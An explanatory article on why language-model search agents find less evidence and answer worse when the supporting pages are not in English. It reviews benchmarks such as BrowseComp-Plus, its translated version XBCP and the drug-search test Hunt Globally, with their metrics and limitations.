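# Why language-model search agents do worse when the evidence is not in English

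## How a search agent works and where language enters

A search agent is a language model that searches for information before it answers. It writes a query, reads the search results, opens some of the pages, and repeats this until it has enough to reply. OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research and Perplexity are commercial examples. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested these agents on questions whose supporting pages are in the same language as the question. But for many people, companies and products outside the United States, the relevant pages are in another language, and sometimes the information is available only in that language. Search agents then find less of the evidence and get more answers wrong.

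### The loop

Most search agents follow a pattern that goes back to *ReAct* (2022), in which a language model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as running a search. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers, sums up the current version as "plan, retrieve, read, update, and synthesize".

*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) describes the process more exactly. The agent first splits its task into sub-questions and keeps a history for each one. At every step, it writes out its reasoning based on that history, chooses an action (issue a query, open a page), receives an observation from the web, and adds the action and observation to the history. When a stopping criterion is met, it records a result for that sub-question. At the end, it combines the results into one answer. Apart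 from what the model remembers from training, the history is its only source of information, so a poor early query also damages later queries.

A query is a short string of search words. The retriever ranks documents against the query and returns the top few. In the *BrowseComp-Plus* tests (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the agent got five results per search and saw only the first 512 tokens of each (a token is a word or a piece of one). *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents ten Google results per query.

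The agent can then open a page, if it has a tool for that. When Chen and colleagues added such a tool, the share of questions that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered correctly rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. The agent doesn't always see the full text of the page, however. In Zeng and colleagues' set-up, a second language model summarises each page before the agent sees it, and the software cuts every tool result off at 10,000 characters.

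After each result, the agent either searches again or stops. Models differ widely in how often they search. Chen and colleagues counted more than 20 searches per question for GPT-5 and fewer than one, on average, for the open model Qwen3-32B, although the prompt told both to use the search tool. Test designers also set a limit, which in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is 250 steps or 256,000 tokens, after which an extra prompt requires a final answer. An agent that has found nothing useful therefore still replies, and its reply looks much like any other. The prompt in *BrowseComp-Plus*, for example, asks for an explanation with citations, a short exact answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%.

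### Three languages in one search

The *prompt language* is the language of the user's question. The *query language* is the language of a search the agent issues, and it can change from one search to the next. The *evidence language* is the language of the page that contains the needed fact. When the question and the page are both in English, the queries usually are too, so there is no need to distinguish the three.

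Suppose instead that an analyst asks in English which shipyard was the largest customer of Saebyeol Precision in 2025. Saebyeol Precision is a small Korean valve maker, invented for this example. It has no English website, and only its annual report, filed in Korean, lists its customers. The prompt language is English, the evidence language is Korean, and the agent chooses the query language. Each step of the loop can now fail even when all the others work.

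The agent may mistake the company for a better-known one with a similar name before it starts searching. Background knowledge seems to help with this. In *PolitNuggets*, Zhu (2026) had agents assemble the careers of 400 politicians from the web, and found that models that could write more of a biography from memory also discovered more of the missing facts. Zhu thinks such knowledge helps a model tell entities apart and word its queries.

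The agent may write a poor query, most obviously by searching only in English, but a Korean query can fail too if it gets the firm's name wrong. The Korean name is 새별정밀. An agent translating the English name back into Korean might render "Precision" as 정확 (accuracy) or "Saebyeol" as 샛별 (the morning star), and neither form appears in the filing. The English and Korean names are aliases, or different names for one entity, and a wrong alias can make an otherwise sensible search fail.

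Even with the right query, the agent may fail to reach the filing because the search engine has never indexed the regulator's site or because the site blocks automated readers. The engine may also have indexed the filing but ranked it fortieth, while the search tool returns only the first ten results.

The agent may also see the filing in its results but skip it, because the results show only a Korean cover page that lists no customers. It may open the filing but get a summary that leaves out the customer table. It may reach the table and confuse 매출처, a firm the company sells to, with 매입처, a firm it buys from. It would then report a steel mill that supplies the company as its largest customer. Or it may stop searching too early because it found a 2019 English trade article that names a former customer.

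Finally, the agent may get the answer from the filing but cite the trade article, so the analyst can't check the answer. It could state 90% confidence in all of these cases.

Language also affects grading. Another language model usually compares the agent's answer with the answer key, and Lu and colleagues had to rewrite the grader's instructions so that 서울 and "Seoul" would count as the same city.

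Of the three languages, the query language is the only one the agent controls. The *BrowseComp-Plus* prompt does not mention it. *MARS* (2026), a project that trains agents to search Wikipedia across languages, makes the choice explicit. Its prompt describes the language of the question as "a useful starting point", warns that another edition may cover the subject better, and tells the agent to translate or transliterate names into the form that edition is likely to use. Zeng and colleagues argue that the search language determines which part of the web an agent effectively sees, so the agent also has to recognise when its view is incomplete. This is difficult because ten plausible English results give no hint that the answer is in a Korean document.

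### BrowseComp, the common ancestor

Many of the tests derive from BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2025. People wrote its 1,266 English questions to be hard to solve but easy to check, and each has one short answer. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research, failed to answer them. A typical question asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, is known for his humour, once had help from selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Other researchers have since written Chinese and Korean counterparts.

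BrowseComp runs on the live web, so a score reflects the model, the search engine and the state of the web that day. Chen and colleagues built *BrowseComp-Plus* to separate these factors. They kept 830 of the questions and replaced the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators verified which documents support each answer, an average of 6.1 per question, so researchers can score searching separately from answering.

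### What the scores count

*Accuracy* is the share of questions an agent answers correctly. It suits BrowseComp, where every question has one answer.

Many real requests have several correct answers. Suppose the analyst now wants every Korean supplier of a certain shipyard, and there are ten. The agent names six companies, but only five of them are suppliers.

- *Precision* is the share of what the agent named that is correct: 5 of 6, or 83%.
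- *Recall* is the share of what it should have named that it did name: 5 of 10, or 50%.
- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 62.5%. It is low whenever either one is low.

*Evidence recall* applies the same idea to documents. For example, a question might have six known supporting documents. The agent's first search returns two of them, its second returns one of those again plus a new one, and its third returns none. Together, the searches returned three of the six, so evidence recall is 50%. A document counts if the search tool returned it, whether or not the agent read it.

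An agent can therefore retrieve every supporting document and still answer wrongly. It can also answer correctly with much of the evidence missing, by guessing, by relying on memory, or by happening to find a page that contains the answer. Questions in *BrowseComp-Plus* have 6.1 supporting documents on average, of which only 2.9 contain the final answer. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 with the strongest retriever reached an evidence recall of 79.0% and an accuracy of 70.1%.

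A separate score, *calibration error*, measures the gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If an agent gives ten answers at 90% confidence and six are correct, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points on those ten.

Users can notice precision errors more easily than recall errors. The wrong company in the analyst's list has a name and usually a citation to check, and somebody who knows the industry may spot it at a glance. Nothing in the list shows that five suppliers are missing. A recall error can also occur inside the agent, after the search has found the right source. In *MuninAI* (2026), a research agent that academic groups can run on their own machines, the screening step can discard a relevant paper that the search retrieved, so the finding never reaches the final document. *MuninAI* calls such a miss "silent and unrecoverable". An analyst who reads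 no Korean would struggle to notice that Korean sources are absent.

Omissions can also be costly, because a list of drug candidates is not much use to an investor if the best one is missing, even if every entry is correct. *Hunt Globally* (2026), from a company that builds a search agent for drug investors, argues that many new candidates now originate outside the United States and that their developers disclose them mainly through regional channels in languages other than English.

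There is some evidence that search agents do err mainly by omission. In the politicians test, Zhu gave the strongest model, Grok-4-Fast, each person's Wikipedia article and scored it on career facts that the article lacked:

| Politicians | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.890 | 0.703 |
| Other countries | 0.872 | 0.620 |

Precision is almost the same for the two groups, but recall drops by eight points. Language may not account for the whole drop, because the Americans in the sample are members of Congress and the others are cabinet ministers, whose careers may be documented differently.

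The recall figures are probably also too high. No complete list of true facts about a politician exists, so Zhu built one by pooling what the agents found across many runs and having another model check each fact against the pages. A fact that no agent found is not on the list, so missing it doesn't lower any agent's recall. If all the agents search some countries' sources badly, recall for those countries will look better than it is.

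### Four proposed causes

Three explanations for the gap run through Zhu's paper.

*Query reformulation* covers whether the agent tries a useful language, uses the right names, and changes its approach when the results are thin. *Source availability* covers whether a page with the fact exists, in English or at all, and whether the search tool can reach it. Zhu points to a shortage of English-language sources and to government archives that are awkward to process. *Language understanding* covers how well the model understands a page once it is open. Models whose performance dropped more when extracting facts from non-English passages also did worse on the non-American politicians.

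The work of Lu and colleagues points to a fourth candidate, the *matching* of query and page. Even if the agent words its query well and the filing is in the index, the retriever may not connect them. BM25, a standard retriever that scores documents by the words they share with the query, has very few shared words to score when the query is in English and the document is in Korean. Dense retrievers, which compare queries and documents as vectors, can in principle match across the two languages, with varying success.

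These causes are hard to tell apart. If the analyst's agent doesn't find the annual report, its record of searches looks the same whether the search engine never had the report or ranked it fortieth. Researchers separate the causes by holding parts of the process fixed. They can use a closed collection of documents that is known to contain the evidence, or run an oracle test, in which they give the agent all the supporting documents so that only reading and reasoning can fail.

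The causes can also worsen one another, because the agent's earlier steps affect its later ones. An agent that reads Korean poorly may open a page that gives the company's correct Korean name, miss it, and keep searching under the wrong name.

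## What happens when only the evidence changes language

Researchers can't measure the effect of language by comparing a Korean test with an English one, because the questions also differ in difficulty and in how much the web holds about their subjects. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by translating the documents that support the answers in BrowseComp-Plus, the English test with a closed collection of documents, while keeping the questions the same. A large drop in scores should then come from the translation. It is less clear whether real Korean or Yoruba pages would cause the same drop, which depends on how the researchers built both tests.

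### The English original

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus by giving OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question with its answer and asking it for web pages that support every clue. One question asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 on the traditions, science and culinary side of a food. The publication has three co-authors, including an assistant professor in West Bengal and another with a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread". The three supporting pages are the article's abstract, a staff page from an Indian institute of technology, and the profile of a research officer with a doctorate from Dublin.

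Of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions, o3 gave no usable evidence for 124, and the researchers couldn't download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours reviewing the remaining 1,005, of which 830 were kept. The students marked the passage that supports each clue, checked that the passages together were enough to answer the question, and looked for replacements where o3's pages were inadequate.

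The collection also needs pages that look relevant but don't help answer the questions. To find them, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler searches, ran these through Google, and added up to 100 results from each search. The collection has 100,195 documents, and only about one in twenty is evidence for at least one question.

In an oracle test, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions, and annotators confirmed that the documents contained enough to answer the rest. Researchers still use the collection unchanged. For example, *CORE* (2026), a search method for research agents published in November, reports results on the same questions and documents.

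### Translating the evidence

The translated version, Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus (XBCP), appeared in June 2026. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate the evidence into eleven languages: Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They left documents assigned to English, the twelfth evidence language, unchanged. There are 5,040 evidence documents, counting a document once for every question it supports.

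The researchers arranged these documents in two ways. In the cross-lingual arrangement, all the evidence for a question is in one language. If the bread question were assigned Korean, the abstract, the staff page and the research officer's profile would all be in Korean. Each language gets 69 or 70 questions. In the multilingual arrangement, the researchers assigned languages to documents at random, 420 documents to each language, so the abstract might be in Zulu, the staff page in German and the profile in English. In both arrangements, the agent receives the question in English and should answer in English.

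Professional bilingual annotators compared 200 translations in each of the eleven languages with the originals and scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. All the averages were above 4, which on this scale means minor errors that don't affect overall comprehension. Average accuracy ranged from 4.89 for Portuguese to 4.10 for Zulu.

### The drop

The four agents in the main experiment all run on models with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. The table shows their accuracy with the strongest of the five retrievers, a dense retriever called Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Evidence recall is in brackets, and all figures are percentages.

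| Agent | Original documents | Multilingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 (72.8) | 48.8 (59.8) | 42.3 (53.8) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 (43.1) | 18.2 (28.1) | 18.0 (26.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 (48.2) | 14.6 (29.9) | 15.2 (28.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 (42.9) | 12.1 (24.6) | 11.9 (24.0) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses 16 points in the multilingual arrangement and 22 in the cross-lingual one. The other three agents lose 20 to 23 points in each. The same loss in points is proportionally larger for a weaker agent. In the cross-lingual arrangement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers about two thirds as many questions correctly as it did with the original documents, while Qwen3.6 answers a little under half as many and GPT-OSS-20B just over a third.

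A model's score on the English documents doesn't fully predict how much its score drops on the cross-lingual ones. Lu and colleagues also ran Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of search, but left it out of the main results because it didn't reliably state its confidence. It scored 39.6% on the English documents, about the same as Qwen3.6, but 25.1% on the cross-lingual ones, seven points higher than Qwen3.6. Training on long searches may therefore also help across languages, though one model is weak evidence.

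These scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how good a model is. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 83.4% on the original BrowseComp at its maximum reasoning effort, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro did clearly better in the multilingual arrangement than in the cross-lingual one, possibly because some of its evidence stayed in English. When each document's language is random, a question with six supporting documents has about a 41% chance of keeping at least one in English. A strong agent could take names and dates from that page for its next searches. In the cross-lingual arrangement, a question assigned to Zulu has only Zulu evidence. This is a guess, but it would explain why weaker agents, which make less use of each page they find, did not benefit this way.

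### More searching does not close the gap

The agents searched more when the evidence was in other languages, but they still did worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 28.5 searches per question on the original documents to 34.9 on the cross-lingual ones, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 25.4 to 30.5.

Lu and colleagues tested this more directly with GPT-OSS-20B, which has three settings for how much it reasons and searches far more often at the higher ones. The translated documents in this test are the cross-lingual ones.

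| Effort | Documents | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Original | 15.2% | 18.2% | 2.1 |
| Low | Translated | 4.9% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Medium | Original | 32.9% | 42.9% | 13.2 |
| Medium | Translated | 11.9% | 24.0% | 14.2 |
| High | Original | 36.0% | 52.5% | 26.3 |
| High | Translated | 15.2% | 33.4% | 28.7 |

With translated evidence, the agent needs the highest effort setting and almost 29 searches to match the accuracy it gets from two searches in English. Both produce 126 correct answers, though the exact tie is a coincidence. More effort improves accuracy in every condition, but the gap between English and translated evidence stays at about 21 points at medium and high effort.

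At high effort, the searches returned 33.4% of the translated evidence, almost twice the 18.2% they returned in English at low effort, but the agent did not answer more questions correctly. Some of the loss therefore seems to arise after the search tool has returned a useful document. The comparison is rough, because finding half of the evidence for a question may not help the agent answer it.

### A correction for the English questions

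The cross-lingual scores slightly understate the loss, because 70 of the 830 questions were randomly assigned English and kept their original evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 351 of the 830 questions correctly (42.3%), including 50 of the 70 in English (71.4%). Excluding the English group leaves 301 correct answers to 760 questions, so its accuracy on translated evidence is 39.6%. The same correction lowers accuracy to 15.7% for Qwen3.6, 12.9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9.1% for GPT-OSS-20B.

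The English group should also be excluded from the English baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 537 questions correctly with the original documents. If 50 of those were from the English group, it answered 487 of the other 760 correctly, or 64.1%. Its loss on the questions whose evidence changed language would then be 24.5 points, about two points more than the loss calculated from the published figures.

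This correction doesn't work for the multilingual scores, because almost every question in that setting mixes languages. One document in twelve is still in English, which probably makes the setting a little easier too.

### Could the gap be chance?

Lu and colleagues ran each combination of agent, retriever and collection once. Agents can behave differently from run to run, so any single score could be too high or too low, and this error could widen or narrow the measured gap.

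Chen and colleagues had already run GPT-OSS-20B on the original documents with the same retriever, which gives a rough check on the size of the problem. They got 13.4%, 29.9% and 34.6% at low, medium and high effort, compared with 15.2%, 32.9% and 36.0% in the later runs. The later scores may all be higher because the two groups used different models to grade the answers. Differences of one to three points can't explain a gap of 20, but they are a reason to ignore small differences, such as the half point between GPT-OSS-120B's multilingual and cross-lingual scores.

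### Why the true gap may be smaller

XBCP uses translated evidence in place of pages originally written in Korean or Yoruba, and some of the differences between the two make XBCP harder than a real search.

Most of the collection appears to have stayed in English. Lu and colleagues describe translating only the evidence, and their analysis of citation errors counts cases in which an agent cited an "English negative document", meaning a distractor. Given an English query about the bread article, the retriever would then have to find one Korean abstract among tens of thousands of English pages, many of which Google returned for very similar searches. Retrievers tend to favour documents in the language of the query, so this probably makes the drop larger. The setup is partly realistic, since anyone who searches the web in English faces the same competition. But the drop then reflects both the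 difficulty of matching across languages and the advantage distractors get from being in the same language as the query. Translating the distractors as well, even for a single language, would show how much each contributes.

The treatment of names is harder to defend. GPT-5.4's instructions were to translate everything, "including proper nouns", and to use established translations of well-known titles. Real Korean pages often give a foreign name in Latin letters beside the Korean version, which an English query can match. The assistant professor in the bread question probably has no established Korean name, so GPT-5.4 would have to invent a spelling and the agent would have to guess it. URLs and email addresses stay unchanged, which preserves a few names, but translating the rest should still widen the gap overall, especially for BM25 and for languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

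Names in the answers are also a problem. An agent that reads the bread article's title in Korean has to translate it back into English, and may produce something like "Basics of Baking: Bread Science". The grader's instructions allow for translations, but a strict grader could still mark this answer wrong.

Translation errors also lower scores only when the evidence is translated. The translations averaged 4.1 out of 5, but a BrowseComp answer can depend on one date or surname, and a page can score well overall with that one detail wrong. These errors probably don't explain much of the gap. When Qwen3.6 received all the supporting documents directly, it still answered 89% of the questions correctly in the cross-lingual arrangement, so most of the needed facts survived translation. Experts rated the Spanish translations highest, at 4.87 for accuracy, yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 42.0%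 of the questions correctly with Spanish evidence, against 71.4% with English. Each of those groups has about 70 questions, so the difference between them is imprecise, but it is hard to attribute to poor translation.

Finally, the limit on the length of search results may distort the comparison. Chen and colleagues showed the agent 512 tokens of each document and found that, for 86.5% of the questions, this text included the answer in at least one document. Lu and colleagues followed the same protocol. But most language models need more tokens for a passage in Yoruba or Korean than in English. If the limit stayed at 512, the agent saw less of each translated document, and some answers would have been cut off.

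### Why it may be larger

XBCP keeps the people, books and companies from an English test, and the models may already know about them. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any search tool, answered 22.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

Newer models can answer more questions from memory. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions to a much larger collection of documents, revising 43 of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 52.5% of the 80 without searching and 85.0% with search. A model can use what it remembers whatever language the evidence is in, so memory can keep its score from falling as far when the documents are translated. Memory would not help with a question about an obscure Korean valve maker, so the gap between English and non-English evidence should be larger there.

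But memory can also widen the gap. Agents often guess an answer and then search for confirmation. In *LiveBrowseComp*, more than half of the queries started from the agent's own ideas rather than from anything it had read. When the researchers removed all supporting documents from the collection, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell to 7.0%, far below its score with no search at all. It had evidently abandoned correct guesses that it couldn't confirm. Translated evidence may have a milder version of this effect, so some of the measured loss may come from answers that the model knew but gave up. This can't be the main explanation, because GPT-OSS-120B lost as many points as DeepSeek-V4-Pro even though it answered only 3.1% of the questions from memory in Chen and colleagues' test.

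The collection may also contain relevant documents that nobody labelled as evidence, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. XBCP would treat these as distractors and leave them in English, so an agent could answer from one of them without reading any Korean. That would make the gap look smaller than it is.

An agent that does search in Korean has a much easier task than it would on the real web. If the distractors are in English, nearly all of the Korean documents in the collection are translated evidence, about 420 of them. The agent therefore has very few Korean pages to sort through, whereas a Korean query on the real web would also return pages about competitors and namesakes, and old news articles.

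The small size of the collection matters in English too. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues argue that small collections built around a test's own questions are a limited guide to how search methods perform elsewhere, and their alternative has 553 million documents. Chen and colleagues added web pages to bring their collection to 9.8 million documents. The ranking of the agents and retrievers didn't change, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with the strongest retriever fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. The experiment doesn't show how a larger collection affects the language gap, because the added pages and the evidence were all in English. More English distractors would presumably make translated evidence even harder to find with an English query.

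The largest omission in XBCP is that it doesn't count the losses that occur when a source is missing or out of reach. Chen and colleagues dropped every question for which they couldn't download a page or find enough support, and translation keeps all the remaining evidence in the collection, so the evidence always exists and the search tool can return it. Someone looking for the customers of a Korean valve maker may find that no source lists them, or that the search tool can't reach the one that does.

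## Finding drugs and companies outside the United States

*Hunt Globally*, a test from February 2026, runs on the live web rather than on a closed collection like XBCP's, so a page may be missing, blocked or hard to find. The agent must list every drug in development that meets an investor's criteria. Its list is then checked for one particular drug, usually one announced mainly in regional, non-English outlets. Six of the nine commercial systems compared found fewer than half of these drugs.

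The cause could be the language, the country or the obscurity of the drugs, and the test doesn't separate these explanations. Other studies that keep everything in English and change only the country find small gaps for some countries and large ones for others.

### Starting from the drug

A test that asks agents to find every match needs an answer key. If the key is pooled from the agents' own finds, as Zhu's is, it leaves out whatever they all missed. *Hunt Globally* tried to avoid this by first finding drugs in local news reports and then writing a question for each one.

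The researchers chose ten regions and two to five news outlets for each, such as Pharmcube in China, BioSpectator in Korea and Ärzteblatt in Germany. For each outlet, they used OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research and Google's Gemini Deep Research to search for local-language announcements about drugs in human trials or at earlier stages. They instructed both agents to avoid company and drug names and use general phrases, such as "government grant" or "phase I initiated", so that famous firms wouldn't dominate the results. The searches produced 1,255 programmes. Some of these came from English-language news, because the outlets included a few in the United States and Australia.

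Another agent then checked, in English and the local language, that each drug was real and still in development, and matched its local names and code names to the English ones. It also recorded the developer, the disease, the biological target and any trials, with a quotation and a source for each fact. The researchers removed false finds, well-known drugs already approved worldwide, and drugs that had featured in the major US trade press or in a deal with a large drug company, which left 798 drugs.

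Next, they searched Google for each drug in English and in its local language, and counted the pages of results. They required at most nine pages in English and at least one in the local language for "the fraction of the assets" in the final set, but the paper doesn't say what fraction. At ten results a page, nine pages is about 90 results, so some of these drugs have a fair amount of English coverage.

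To make the questions realistic, the researchers collected 48 real questions from investors and had GPT-5.2 turn them into templates. For each drug, GPT-5.2 then filled in a template to make a question that had the drug among its correct answers but didn't reveal its name, code or trial number. One question asks for all drugs in development for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another asks for small-molecule cancer drugs that change how cells display proteins to the immune system, have shown an effect on tumours in living organisms, and have at most three direct competitors further along in development. Software checked that each drug fitted its question, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The final test has 22 pairs of a question and a known drug.

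### What the lists left out

The question about Duchenne muscular dystrophy has many correct answers, but recall depends only on the known drug. A grading model with web search checks whether the agent's list includes that drug under any of its names. Recall is the share of the 22 questions for which the list includes the known drug. For precision, the grading model checks every entry on every list against the question. If an agent lists 30 drugs, 24 of which fit, but omits the known one, its precision on that question is 80% and its recall is zero.

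Other find-all tests have full answer keys. *MExAS* (2026) covers law, medicine, programming and fact-checking, and scores each list against all the correct answers in a fixed collection of documents. This measures recall more fully, but nobody has a complete list of the world's drug programmes to score against. There are also find-all tests in other languages, such as *Ko-WideSearch* (2026) in Korean.

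| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bioptic Agent | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Deep Think | 64% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Research | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 50% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 74% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 41% | 48% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 37% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 36% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18% | 68% |
| Exa Websets | 18% | 52% |

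The first row shows the researchers' own agent. Among the others, GPT-5.2 had the most uneven precision and recall. About two thirds of the drugs it listed fitted the question, but it missed 18 of the 22 known ones. Eight of the nine commercial systems had lower recall than precision, although the difference for Gemini 3 Pro was only one point. The exception, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, found more of the known drugs than any other commercial system, but almost half of its entries were wrong.

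As in the politicians test, most of these systems therefore failed more by missing drugs that fit than by listing drugs that don't. But comparing recall with precision exaggerates this difference. Recall is measured on known drugs that the researchers chose partly because they are hard to find, while precision covers every drug an agent lists, including famous American ones. An agent that listed only famous drugs could score 100% on precision and zero on recall.

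The researchers had found each drug using OpenAI's or Google's deep-research system, with instructions that named the outlet and the language. Given only the investor's question, OpenAI's system listed 37% of the drugs. The results aren't directly comparable, because a news item may not mention the criteria in the question, and Google's system may have made many of the original finds. Still, a search tool could probably have found most of the announcements, and the agents either didn't look in the right place or didn't recognise what they saw.

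### Searching in English and Chinese at once

The researchers address this problem by searching in more than one language from the start. Their agent gives the question to two copies of GPT-5.2, one told to search mainly in English and the other mainly in Chinese, and merges the results. A validator then checks each candidate against the question, and another model removes duplicates listed under different names.

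After each round, a "coach" model reads the record of searches, sites and rejected candidates, and proposes three narrower searches. For a question about RNA-targeting drugs for hepatitis B, one of these covered trial registries and company disclosures in Japan and Taiwan. The proposals form a tree, and the agent scores each branch by multiplying its precision by the number of new, valid drugs it added. If a search returns 20 candidates, of which ten fit and four are new, it scores 0.5 × 4 = 2. The agent then picks the next branch by the highest value of

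average score + 1.2 × √(log(visits to the parent branch) ÷ visits to this branch)

The second term favours branches the agent has seldom tried, and an untried branch always goes first. This is meant to stop the agent from going over the same sources. When the researchers just kept asking GPT-5.2 for more drugs, its score stopped improving at a much lower level.

The full agent's recall corresponds to 16 of the 22 known drugs, compared with four for GPT-5.2 on its own. It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from searching in Chinese. The researchers also ran a version without the tree or the separate language searchers. It did about as well as the full agent for five rounds and then stopped improving, even though it used 50 searcher runs over ten rounds and the full agent used 20. Either missing feature could explain the later difference.

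The tie over the first five rounds is weak evidence that the Chinese searcher is not the main reason the agent beats plain GPT-5.2. But the reduced version could also search in Chinese, and by then it had used 25 runs, while the full agent had used ten. Removing only the Chinese searcher would be a better test. Reporting recall for each language would also help, because the drugs come from Korean, Japanese, Portuguese and other outlets as well, and a Chinese searcher should help mainly with drugs from Chinese outlets. The published results give only one recall figure for each system.

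### How far to trust the scores

Recall is calculated from 22 yes-or-no verdicts, so the uncertainty is large. The agent scored 16 out of 22, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 87%, and plain GPT-5.2 scored 4 out of 22, with an interval of about 7% to 39%. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the agent's lead. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Deep Think is only two drugs, which could easily be luck. The published figure for OpenAI Deep Research, 37.2%, doesn't match any whole number out of 22, so that system may have had a different number of questions or more than one run.

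Precision is calculated from many more verdicts, but the method favours the researchers' own agent. The researchers appear to have tuned the agent's validator and the precision grader by the same procedure, so the agent discards entries that the grader is likely to reject. The other systems submit their lists without such a filter. Experts who audited the grader's positive verdicts agreed with 88% of them.

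The validator may also have raised the agent's recall. The researchers used it to approve the pairs of questions and drugs when they built the test, so it was unlikely to reject a known drug that the agent found.

Most of the researchers work for Bioptic, the company that offers the agent. *LLM-Based Agent for Competitive Landscape Mapping in Drug Asset Due Diligence* (Vinogradov, Vinogradova and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version had 83% recall at finding a drug's competitors, compared with 65% for OpenAI Deep Research. The two teams overlap heavily, so the results are not independent. OpenAI's recall was lower in the later test than in the earlier one, which fits the idea that locally announced drugs are harder to find, but the tests differ in many other ways.

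The biggest gap in the evidence is that *Hunt Globally*, which set out to pick drugs with little English coverage, reports no results for a matched group of American drugs. A drug from a small laboratory in Ohio with equally few pages about it might be just as hard to find.

### Separating the country from the language

To find out what causes the omissions, researchers would need to vary the country and the evidence language separately. That gives four groups:

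| | Evidence in English | Evidence in another language |
|---|---|---|
| **US entity** | A Boston biotech firm in the US trade press. This group is the baseline. | A Boston firm whose Japanese partner publishes the trial results only in Japanese. A drop from the baseline shows the effect of language. |
| **Non-US entity** | A Melbourne firm in the Australian trade press. A drop shows the effect of the country. | A Seoul firm that only Korean outlets cover. A drop combines both effects. |

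In a hypothetical example, agents find 80% of the drugs in the baseline group, 60% of the US drugs with Japanese evidence, 70% of the Australian drugs and 40% of the Korean ones. Changing only the language lowers the rate by 20 points, and changing only the country lowers it by 10. Changing both lowers it by 40, which is 10 points more than the two separate drops combined. The extra loss could arise because an agent with no information about a Korean firm is also less likely to produce the firm's Korean name.

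The drugs in the four groups would have to match in other ways, such as stage of development, disease, size of company and number of web pages. Otherwise the measured effect of country would include the effects of these differences. Even with good matching, it would still combine the effects of several things, including how much the model already knows and how local institutions publish their data.

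*Hunt Globally* mostly covers the bottom-right group. XBCP varies the language but keeps the entities the same. No study seems to have tested search agents on all four groups, and none isolates the effect of nationality. Several studies do compare countries while keeping the language fixed, and one varies both country and language but involves no searching.

### Comparisons in English

*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the left-hand column. It has 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on government web pages in the United States, Australia and Canada, with the same number of pages for each country, level of government and policy area. The pages and questions are all in English. Ten search agents averaged 63.4% on the US questions, 62.0% on the Australian ones and 59.1% on the Canadian ones.

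The level of government mattered more than the country, with agents averaging 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones. Agents may therefore struggle more with an obscure source at home than with a well-documented one abroad. Each question comes from a particular page, so the questions differ between countries, and harder Canadian pages could account for some of the four-point gap. All three countries are also rich and mostly English-speaking.

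*FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested agents on 271 questions about US companies and 229 about companies elsewhere. For example, agents had to find what inventories a German chemicals maker held at the end of 2020. The agents could search the web and query a structured financial database.

| Model | US | Non-US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93.4% | 87.8% | 5.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 88.2% | 4.4 points |
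| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 87.8% | 2.6 points |

Only the gap for Claude is clearly larger than chance would produce with samples of this size. Kim and Huang traced it to how the database labels financial years. The database lists the year from April 2022 to March 2023 under 2022, while the agents usually requested 2023. This mismatch affects firms whose financial year doesn't end in December, which are more common outside the United States. Among firms with a December year-end, Claude scored 95.8% on non-US companies and 95.6% on US ones.

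The apparent gap between nationalities was therefore largely due to date labels. However, the comparison is limited because its "US" group includes foreign companies that trade on US exchanges, and because Kim and Huang work for the company that supplies the database. An agent using the database also avoids much of the work it would have to do on the open web, where a small foreign company's accounts may be far harder to find.

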